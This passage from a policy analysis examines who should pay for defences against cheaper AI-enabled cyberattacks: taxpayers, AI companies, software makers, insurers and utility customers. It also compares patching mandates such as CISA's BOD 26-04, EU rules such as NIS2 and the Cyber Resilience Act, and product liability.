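For example, a water utility might be able to buy a security control for $100,000 that would prevent an expected $60,000 of its own losses and $500,000 of its customers'. The utility would lose $40,000 by buying the control, so it wouldn't buy it, even though society as a whole would gain $460,000. A government could change this decision in several ways.

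| Policy | Utility's net result if it buys | Does it buy? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$40,000 | No | Customers bear $500,000 of expected losses |
| Subsidy of $50,000 | +$10,000 | Yes | The government also pays utilities that would have bought anyway |
| Mandate | −$40,000 | Yes, if it complies | The utility lacks the cash or staff |
| Liability for customers' losses | +$460,000 | Yes | The utility can't pay the damages, or doesn't expect to be sued |

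Liability would make the control worth buying if the utility expected to pay for more than 8% of its customers' losses. But many American water utilities belong to towns, so the same customers or local taxpayers would pay the damages. Liability therefore gives a town council a weaker incentive than it gives a company whose shareholders would lose money.

A mandate costs taxpayers almost nothing, and customers can still save more than they pay. If the utility had 2,000 households and added the whole $100,000 to their bills, each would pay $50 and avoid an expected $250 of losses. But the calculation depends on the $500,000 of expected harm to customers, which no utility can measure well. If that harm were $30,000, the utility would be right not to buy and a mandate would waste money.

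### Taxpayers

Taxpayers usually fund public goods, because a government can make everyone contribute. They also have some responsibility for protecting the country from foreign states. But a subsidy can reward owners who neglected their systems, and governments often lose interest in prevention between emergencies.

The main US programme for local defences, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, provided $1 billion over four years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo). Its original term ended in September 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that November to renew it until 2033, and a temporary extension ran to 30 January 2026 (NACo, *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*). Quinlan reported in September 2026 that the Senate had not passed the bill and that the programme had not been renewed (*Restoring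 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*).

State and local associations asked the Senate in June for $300 million for one year, 80% of it for local services. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school and water districts, so the local portion would average roughly $2,700 each. A local government could use that to help pay for a shared service, but not to hire an employee.

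The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a service of that kind. It monitored networks and sent warnings free of charge to about 19,000 state, local and tribal bodies. The federal government stopped funding it on 30 September 2025, and it now charges for membership, according to HSToday's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. Center for Internet Security's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reports that eleven states had agreed to pay for statewide membership by February 2026. Fees suit this service badly because each member's reports help to warn the others. If a poor town leaves to save money, the remaining members no longer get its reports.

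A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the MS-ISAC $50 million a year from fiscal year 2027 and require efforts to bring back lost members (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026)). That would double the earlier federal contribution, according to StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026). This implies that the federal government had been paying about $25 million a year, or roughly $1,300 for each organisation served. Few other defences reach so many weak organisations so cheaply, although the cost doesn't show how many attacks the centre prevented.

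CISA, the federal agency that supports all these bodies, has been shrinking. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. The administration's 2027 budget would cut another $707 million (AFCEA, *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*). Clark and Mannix (2026) write in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that this could require 900 more layoffs, about two fifths of the remaining staff.

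Congress may decide otherwise. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Bennie Thompson, who is expected to chair the House homeland security committee, wants to rebuild CISA's staff, extend the grant programme and do more for water utilities. But the outgoing Congress still had to settle CISA's funding, which ran only to 11 December (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

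Governments, like the companies Murphy and Stone describe, seem more willing to pay for a defence once they have seen the damage from an attack. Teale (2026) reports in *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* that federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding to protect infrastructure after the attacks on water systems in July.

### AI companies

AI companies profit from models that can make attacks cheaper, so there is a case for charging them to help fund shared defences, as governments charge polluters. They also have money and expertise. However, they didn't cause security weaknesses such as a utility's default password, and most of their customers are not criminals. A charge on American developers also wouldn't cover foreign open-weight models, which attackers could use instead.

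So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to give. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's $1 billion programme also includes credits. Credits cost a company less than their face value and can attract future customers.

The non-profit that controls OpenAI may become a larger source of funding. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money between them. Even a small share would exceed the budgets of most of the public programmes described here. But the non-profit can choose its projects and change its priorities, and towns are not entitled to its help.

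A levy would make contributions compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that governments might take around 3% of AI revenue to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and a levy for defence could work the same way. In a hypothetical case, a 1% levy on annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $500 million a year, about twice the average annual budget of the US grant programme. The United States has taxed chemicals and crude oil to help clean up toxic sites, although Congress let those taxes lapse for more than two decades. A levy would charge careful and careless developers the same rate unless the rate varied with how well each one prevents misuse.

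In their reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience has the advantage of putting no costs on AI companies. This is true of the defences themselves, but somebody has to pay for them, including the security testing that Kapoor and Narayanan want for schools, hospitals and small businesses as well as technology companies. They also acknowledge that restricting AI companies is politically attractive partly because the burden falls on those who create the risk. A levy on the companies would have some of that appeal without limiting what they may release.

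### Software makers and the free code they use

A software maker can fix a flaw once for every customer, so spending there often achieves more than spending at each hospital. The maker also decided to ship the product early. Anderson and Moore report that a policy of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can be perfectly rational, because customers reward new features and being first to market. If makers paid more of the losses, they would have a reason to spend longer on testing. But customers would probably pay higher prices, and small firms might leave the market.

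Maintainers of open-source software often earn nothing from it and can't absorb the cost of securing it. The companies that build products on their code are better placed to pay. Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega, a fund for the security of important open-source projects, with $5 million in 2022. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and a related foundation from technology companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many smaller users of open-source software contribute nothing, but these companies behave like the larger firm in Varian's model, which pays because it has so much to lose.

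Germany treats the same code as public infrastructure. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects by late 2024. It pays for maintenance as well as security work, which helps maintainers who need time to handle AI-generated reports more than they need new ones. Users everywhere benefit, so German taxpayers pay for far more protection than they receive. Other governments could benefit from Germany's spending without contributing, but a few million euros a year is cheap for a country whose industry depends on the code.

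### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer has a direct financial reason to improve its customers' security. In theory, it inspects an applicant's systems, charges more for bad practice and learns from claims which controls work. This would also solve part of the buyer's problem, because a lower premium is a signal that non-experts can understand.

Anderson and Moore described cyber insurance in 2006 as underdeveloped and underused, and blamed connected risks. A customer's defences can fail because of a weakness at another organisation, and one flaw in popular software can hit thousands of customers together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If the losses always happen together because of a shared flaw, it pays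 $1 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital, so it charges more or excludes the risk.

The market has grown a great deal since then. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that premiums worldwide reached about $15 billion in 2024, but large attacks remain difficult to insure. Merck's insurers refused a $1.4 billion claim for the 2017 NotPetya attack, arguing that it was an act of war. They lost in two New Jersey courts and settled in 2024. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Insurance may therefore be least reliable in a national emergency, when a utility would need it most.

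The evidence that insurers improve security is modest. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that the benefits had so far been more theoretical than real. After heavy losses to ransomware around that time, many insurers began to demand two-factor login and secure backups. This probably made some customers adopt them sooner. But an organisation that can't meet the conditions can go without insurance, and an insurer that demands much more than its competitors may lose business.

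Insurers have useful data. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about their security with their later claims. Those that patched serious flaws within seven days had about half the risk of an incident, but only 24% patched that fast. Companies that patch quickly probably do other things well too, so the comparison overstates what patching alone achieves. The comparison also doesn't show that the insurers' questions changed anyone's behaviour.

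### Customers

A utility's customers gain most from protecting it, so it is reasonable for them to pay for that protection through their bills. Bills also provide steadier funding than an annual vote in Congress. Since 2023, US federal energy regulators have let electricity companies apply to recover some voluntary cybersecurity spending through their rates.

Spreading the cost of a control across customers works much better for large utilities. A $100,000 control costs $1 per household when 100,000 households share it. A typical small water system serves about 600 people, or perhaps 240 households, and each would have to pay more than $400. Poor households would pay as much as rich ones. The control may not be worth its price for a system of that size, since fewer people would suffer from a failure. A shared monitoring service or a contractor that secures many utilities at once can bring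 the cost per household down to an affordable level.

### What closing the gap would cost

Nobody has a reliable total. The $300 million that state and local groups requested is roughly what they say the old grant programme cost each year, not an estimate of what local governments need. (NACo's total of $1 billion over four years gives a slightly lower average of $250 million.)

The US health department made a more detailed estimate for one sector. When it proposed stricter security rules for health data at the end of 2024, it expected compliance to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. That is over 30 times what the grant programme spent in four years. But the estimate is weak evidence of what defending against AI misuse would cost. It covers particular rules rather than a chosen level of safety, relies on assumptions about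 how much work each organisation would need, and includes data protection that has little to do with AI.

Such totals depend heavily on their assumptions. Monitoring 45,000 small water utilities would cost $225 million a year at $5,000 each and $900 million at $20,000 each, and neither price includes fixing the problems found. A government can start with cheap measures that protect many people, such as restoring a shared warning service, without a precise total, but it needs better figures before it commits billions to replacing equipment early.

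### Staff and administrative capacity

Money also has to reach organisations with the staff to use it. CISA's acting director said in September 2026 that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them started work, they would replace only about a quarter of the people who left. Experience takes longer to replace, and one of those who left had been the driving force behind an important programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August, members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the effect of the cuts because so little was known about it.

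Grant rules also take up administrative time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the grants, at first banned recipients from spending them on MS-ISAC services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FEMA said recipients could buy individual services but not memberships that bundle them, because it couldn't tell whether the price was reasonable. But the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* tells governments that grants can pay for membership too. A town clerk may reasonably decide that working out which rule applies isn't worth the time.

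Kapoor and Narayanan trace problems like this to decades of adding procedures and giving more people the power to block a decision. One example from Congress has little to do with money. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about attacks, was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Both parties and industry wanted a long-term renewal, but Starks reports that Senator Rand Paul, a committee chairman, had been the biggest obstacle.

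Governments could at least measure where capacity is lacking. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for how vulnerable a country is to attack, how well it could cope immediately afterwards and how well it is adapting over the longer term. For cyberattacks, these might include reliance on digital services, how quickly organisations install patches and the supply of newly trained specialists. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail and had no standard for how much capacity is enough.

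National preparedness scores can mislead. The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues found useful for biological risks, ranked the United States first for preparedness in 2019, shortly before COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. National averages also hide the weakest organisations. Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting a country's users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to roughly estimate its supply of security professionals, but a country can have millions of programmers and still have water utilities with no security staff. A local count of unfilled security posts and unmonitored utilities would be more useful to a government deciding where to spend. The government would also need to promise the money for several years, because a town can't responsibly hire a security specialist on a grant that may lapse in twelve months.

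## Mandates and liability as ways to force adoption

A government that won't pay for a defence can still make others responsible for it. It can order the operators of computer systems to install fixes, order manufacturers to sell secure products and keep them updated, or let victims claim damages after an attack. These measures apply to different parties, and some take much longer than others to affect equipment already in use.

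| Tool | How it changes incentives | Effect on equipment already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on operators to patch | Makes delay a breach of the rules, whatever the operator itself stands to lose | Within days or weeks, if a fix exists |
| Duty on manufacturers | Makes security a condition of selling the product | Mostly as owners replace old products |
| Liability after harm | Makes the maker or operator pay for other people's losses | Indirect, and often under older rules |

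Product rules are slow to improve the security of long-lived equipment. The main EU rules apply in full from December 2027. Even if every industrial controller sold from then on were secure, and 5% of installed controllers were replaced each year, it would take until the end of 2037 for half of them to be secure.

### What a patching order achieved in US agencies

CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies. In November 2021 its directive BOD 22-01 created the KEV list and gave agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw on it, usually three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

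*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) offers the best comparison of federal agencies, which are under a binding order to fix the flaws listed in the catalogue, with other organisations. Using internet scans by the security-ratings company Bitsight, which covered more than a million organisations, it found that agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than the others did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%, so even under the order agencies missed nearly half of the most urgent deadlines.

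The difference could come from agencies' legal duty, but they also get scanning and support from CISA. It doesn't come from agencies knowing more about which flaws attackers use, because anyone can read the KEV list. The data cover only internet-facing systems and about a fifth of the list.

According to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek, the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies and by 31% in local governments and critical infrastructure. If the agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as the other groups, the order made their share 59% lower than it would have been. However, CISA was assessing its own programme, and the groups may have started from different levels. Together with Bitsight's data, this is reasonable evidence that the order sped up patching, but it did not make patching reliable. One agency missed a deadline by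 more than three months and was breached through the unpatched software, according to The Register.

### BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that order with BOD 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Agencies now set their deadlines by answering four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
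- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

An agency has three days to fix a listed flaw on an exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or would gain total control. It has 14 or 60 days for less dangerous combinations. For the lowest tier, it can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, as Inside Privacy explains. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in, which a patch alone would not reveal.

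An agency may get more time to fix a flaw if it takes the affected server off the internet, or less if CISA adds the flaw to its list. The directive therefore gives agencies a reason to use compensating controls as well as patches.

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the full timetable. The directive doesn't cover national security systems, and it binds contractors only through their contracts, which agencies have to review. CISA encourages states and infrastructure operators to follow it, according to AFCEA, but cannot order them to.

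The directive does reach some private companies through procurement. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to impose similar patching rules from June 2027. Six days after CISA's announcement, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, and with it their federal business. Their other customers may also benefit if the provider runs the same service for everyone.

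Agencies may struggle to answer the four questions. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published ratings of automation and control for only 45.8% of flaws when the directive came out. His employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, but the gap is still a problem for an agency with three days to act.

In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a federal order now sets no fixed repair date for known flaws in its lowest tier. He thinks CISA is right to prioritise, since agencies would ignore an order to patch everything at once. But the criteria are public, so attackers can work out where unrepaired flaws are likely to remain.

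### The October order on PHP

The PHP emergency was an early test of a three-day deadline. On 21 October, the day the fix came out, CISA urged everyone to install it but had not yet seen attackers use the flaws (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). CISA added the flaws to its list on Monday 26 October and told agencies to fix them by Thursday.

Agencies therefore had three days after the order, or eight days after the fix was released, to install it. CISA told Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, that it counts failed attempts as active exploitation. By that definition, CISA could apparently have listed the flaws several days earlier, because Cloudflare had already counted attempts by 22 October. The delay seems to have done little damage, since it was only on 27 October that Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation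 of PHP flaws*, described what appeared to be the first confirmed success, on a decoy server.

Outsiders cannot tell whether agencies met the deadline, because it is unclear how many federal systems use PHP. Greig cites Censys data showing that owners worldwide had patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services by the deadline. That is about 24% after six days, more than twice what the illustrative curve with a 30-day half-life and 80% coverage would give. Publicity and hosting companies can evidently speed up patching without a legal deadline, though about three quarters of these services remained unpatched.

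### European operators

The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more organisations than CISA can. It applies to 18 sectors, including energy, health and water, and mostly to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage security risks, handle vulnerabilities and report serious incidents. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

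NIS2 sets no deadline for fixing a particular flaw. Sistany describes the directive's vulnerability rules as process obligations, because an organisation must have a procedure and follow it. This leaves room for judgement in a power station, where a hurried update could be dangerous, but it also makes slow patching harder to punish.

Governments were slow to adopt the law itself. National versions were due in October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully complied. An operator's duty can also be removed altogether, as happened when EPA withdrew its water-security memorandum.

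### Rules for manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, record the components they use, and sell products without known exploitable flaws, as far as the risk assessment requires. After the sale they must fix flaws "without delay" and supply free security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

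The support period must normally last at least five years, and longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product for longer. This could help owners of industrial controllers, although manufacturers have some discretion over what is reasonable and might not promise 20 years. Many consumer products will have to install security updates automatically unless the user switches this off. The Act doesn't require this in industrial settings, where an update could interrupt a physical process. Medical devices fall under separate rules, so the Act won't speed up fixes for hospital scanners.

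Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and only to products that reach the market from then on or that the manufacturer substantially modifies. The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Commission has since added rules on when authorities may delay passing on a report, but the main dates had not changed by September 2026.

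Early reporting could make manufacturers act faster. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites research in which software makers patched sooner when an official response team disclosed the flaw. But a manufacturer that finds a flaw and decides not to fix it doesn't have to report the flaw unless it learns that attackers are using it.

Britain's rules are simpler and took effect sooner. Since 29 April 2024, it has banned makers of connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers, from using the same default password on every unit. Makers must also tell buyers how to report flaws and how long security updates will last. The law sets no minimum support period, so a company can sell a product with two years of updates as long as it says so. The password rule removes one of the most common weaknesses at very little cost, but it doesn't cover a water utility's controllers.

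The United States tried a voluntary approach. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. "Secure by design" makes the manufacturer, rather than the customer, responsible for delivering a safe product and keeping it up to date. Signatories promised to show progress within a year on seven goals, including two-factor login, fewer default passwords and wider installation of patches.

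The companies chose their own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Amazon, for example, reported that its cloud customers added a second login factor to more than 750,000 main accounts between April and October 2024. That is a large improvement, but Amazon had announced in 2023, before the pledge existed, that it would require the second factor. The two advisers who led the programme left CISA in April 2025, though CISA's website still promoted secure design in June 2026. The pledge has no penalties or independent audit, so it is weak evidence that voluntary promises change what companies do.

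### Paying for harm

Liability can push manufacturers to adopt defences without a regulator specifying every precaution. A manufacturer that expects to pay damages for an attack has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it. This incentive can exist before anyone sues, but only if the manufacturer believes that victims would sue and win.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software manufacturers more likely to be held liable for security flaws. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A victim has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect if providing it was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is still liable if a criminal exploited the flaw, although a court can reduce the damages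 if the victim negligently failed to install an update.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so a patient hurt because an attack disabled a medical device could seek compensation, but the hospital could not. The directive therefore gives manufacturers much less reason to prevent ransomware against companies than to prevent physical harm to people.

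American software makers have more protection from liability. Licences usually disclaim or limit responsibility, and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would make companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and stop them from disclaiming that liability by contract. It would include a safe harbour from liability for companies that follow a recognised standard for secure development. Congress has not passed such a law. In January 2026 the Trump administration ended a government-wide requirement for federal suppliers to attest that they develop software securely, and let each agency decide whether to require this.

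In 2024, Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law, proposed liability for a short list of obvious product defects and a safe harbour, based on good development practice, for flaws that are harder to avoid. Several US states already offer safe harbours to organisations that hold personal data. Ohio's, from 2018, gives a business a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme follows a recognised framework. A safe harbour gives small firms a clear target but little reason to exceed the standard. If the standard predates cheap AI scanning, a company could qualify while leaving flaws that an hour's scan would find.

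American companies can already be liable for misleading the government. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented how secure they were. This kind of liability depends on public contracts, so it does not cover a private clinic that has the same machine.

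### Compliance without security

An organisation can formally comply with a rule and still be easy to attack. Equifax's 48-hour patching order in 2017 was stricter than CISA's three-day deadline, but it failed because the company didn't know where all the affected software was. This is why BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to identify their exposed machines and let CISA scan them.

Sistany argues that regulators can control only decisions they can see. Outsiders can see an attack on a product but not a manufacturer's private list of unfixed flaws, so EU reporting starts with the attack. If the law instead required manufacturers to fix every flaw they recorded, they could comply by searching less. Lawsuits create a similar incentive, because a record of a flaw that the company chose not to fix is good evidence against it.

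CISA can avoid much of this problem with federal agencies because their scanning systems report flaws to it automatically. One of BOD 26-04's deadlines can start when an agency's own systems record a flaw, even if no one has attacked it. No regulator can see manufacturers' flaws in the same way. Sistany suggests that auditors or buyers could get this access through certification or contracts, and government buyers could start asking for it without a new law. Manufacturers would reasonably worry about leaks, since attackers could use a record of flaws to see where to look.

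### Small firms, hurried patches and uncertain causes

Rules written for large companies can overwhelm small ones, so European legislators included exemptions. NIS2 leaves out most small organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Neither the Act nor the liability directive covers volunteers who publish free code outside any business, but a company that builds the code into a product is responsible for that product. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties under the Act and face no fines.

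These exemptions are sensible for volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing. Exempting small operators has a serious drawback, because many of the organisations slowest to adopt defences are small and so fall outside the mandate. Putting the duty on their suppliers would protect them better, since a two-person utility can't run a compliance programme but can use a product that is secure by default.

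A tight deadline can also make operators install a patch before testing it. The law firm Wiley calls CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and warns that others may mistake them for a schedule for every organisation. Whether haste is justified depends on what the machine does. Suppose waiting from day 3 to day 14 adds a 2% chance of a $1 million break-in, an expected cost of $20,000, while patching on day 3 adds a 1% chance of an outage. Patching early is right if the outage would cost $200,000 (an expected $2,000), but wrong if it would stop a plant at a cost of $5 million (an expected $50,000). The plant would do better to isolate the machine first. CISA's directive allows for this by changing the deadline when a machine goes offline, and agencies can ask for help with unusual cases.

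Manufacturers that are liable for both slow updates and faulty ones have to balance speed against testing. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty update that caused the 2024 outage, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed. Liability for faulty updates gives manufacturers a good reason to test updates on a small group first, but it could also make them slower to send urgent fixes.

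Proving who caused a loss is harder still. An attacker might exploit a manufacturer's flaw, a contractor's poor set-up and an employee's reused password in the same attack. Under the EU directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. In some technically complex cases, they can also presume a defect or a causal link, which the company can then try to disprove. These rules are fair to an injured consumer, but they don't settle how a hospital and its suppliers should divide a large financial loss. Liability has worked more clearly in payments, where banks could trace each transaction and the rules said in advance who would pay.

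### Whether the law can keep up with AI

*Certifying Ghosts*, a July 2026 paper, makes the case that AI has already overtaken the Cyber Resilience Act. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act depends on four assumptions:

1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
3. Attacks are rare and distinct enough to report one by one.
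4. Manufacturers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

He thinks the Act can still work if the first fails, because manufacturers that face thousands of flaws can document which ones they fixed first and why. But if the others fail, a manufacturer can follow every rule and still sell a product whose certificate means little. For example, a camera could pass its assessment on Monday, and on Friday someone could use a new AI model to find a serious flaw in it for $100. The Act wouldn't require a new assessment, because the camera hasn't changed.

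The second assumption is clearly weak, as the repeated AI searches of Firefox showed. But it was already weak for software before AI, and the Act doesn't rely only on the assessment, since the camera's manufacturer would still have to fix the flaw and supply the update throughout the support period.

During the PHP emergency, attempted attacks were widespread, but two security companies retracted claims that attackers had succeeded. A manufacturer in that position would struggle to say when its 24-hour period began. Even so, attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so "actively exploited" is still a useful category.

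For the fourth assumption, Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. VulnCheck's median was still 80 days in early 2026, so the result depends heavily on the sample and method. Even when attacks begin immediately, a manufacturer can protect most of its customers, as WordPress did with automatic updates.

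Mayoral-Vilches goes too far in calling the race unwinnable, but his proposals don't depend on that claim. He wants regulators to reassess products when attackers' abilities change, judge them against a regularly updated model of those abilities, and accept continuous testing and defence by AI agents as part of compliance. The first two would fix a real gap. The evidence for the third is weaker, although in his company's tests on two robots the defending agent cut the attacker's success from 79% to 14% on one and from 75% to 8% on the other. He acknowledges that attackers could target the agent itself and that small manufacturers would bear a cost.

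His argument about timing is stronger. The Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the Act won't apply in full until more than five years after it was proposed. American regulators with existing powers moved much faster in 2026. CISA issued BOD 26-04 two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the directive's full timetable took effect six months later. Legislators could gain some of this speed by setting the general duty in law and letting a regulator update the deadlines and tests. Even with faster rules, owners of old controllers would still have to wait for a product they can install.
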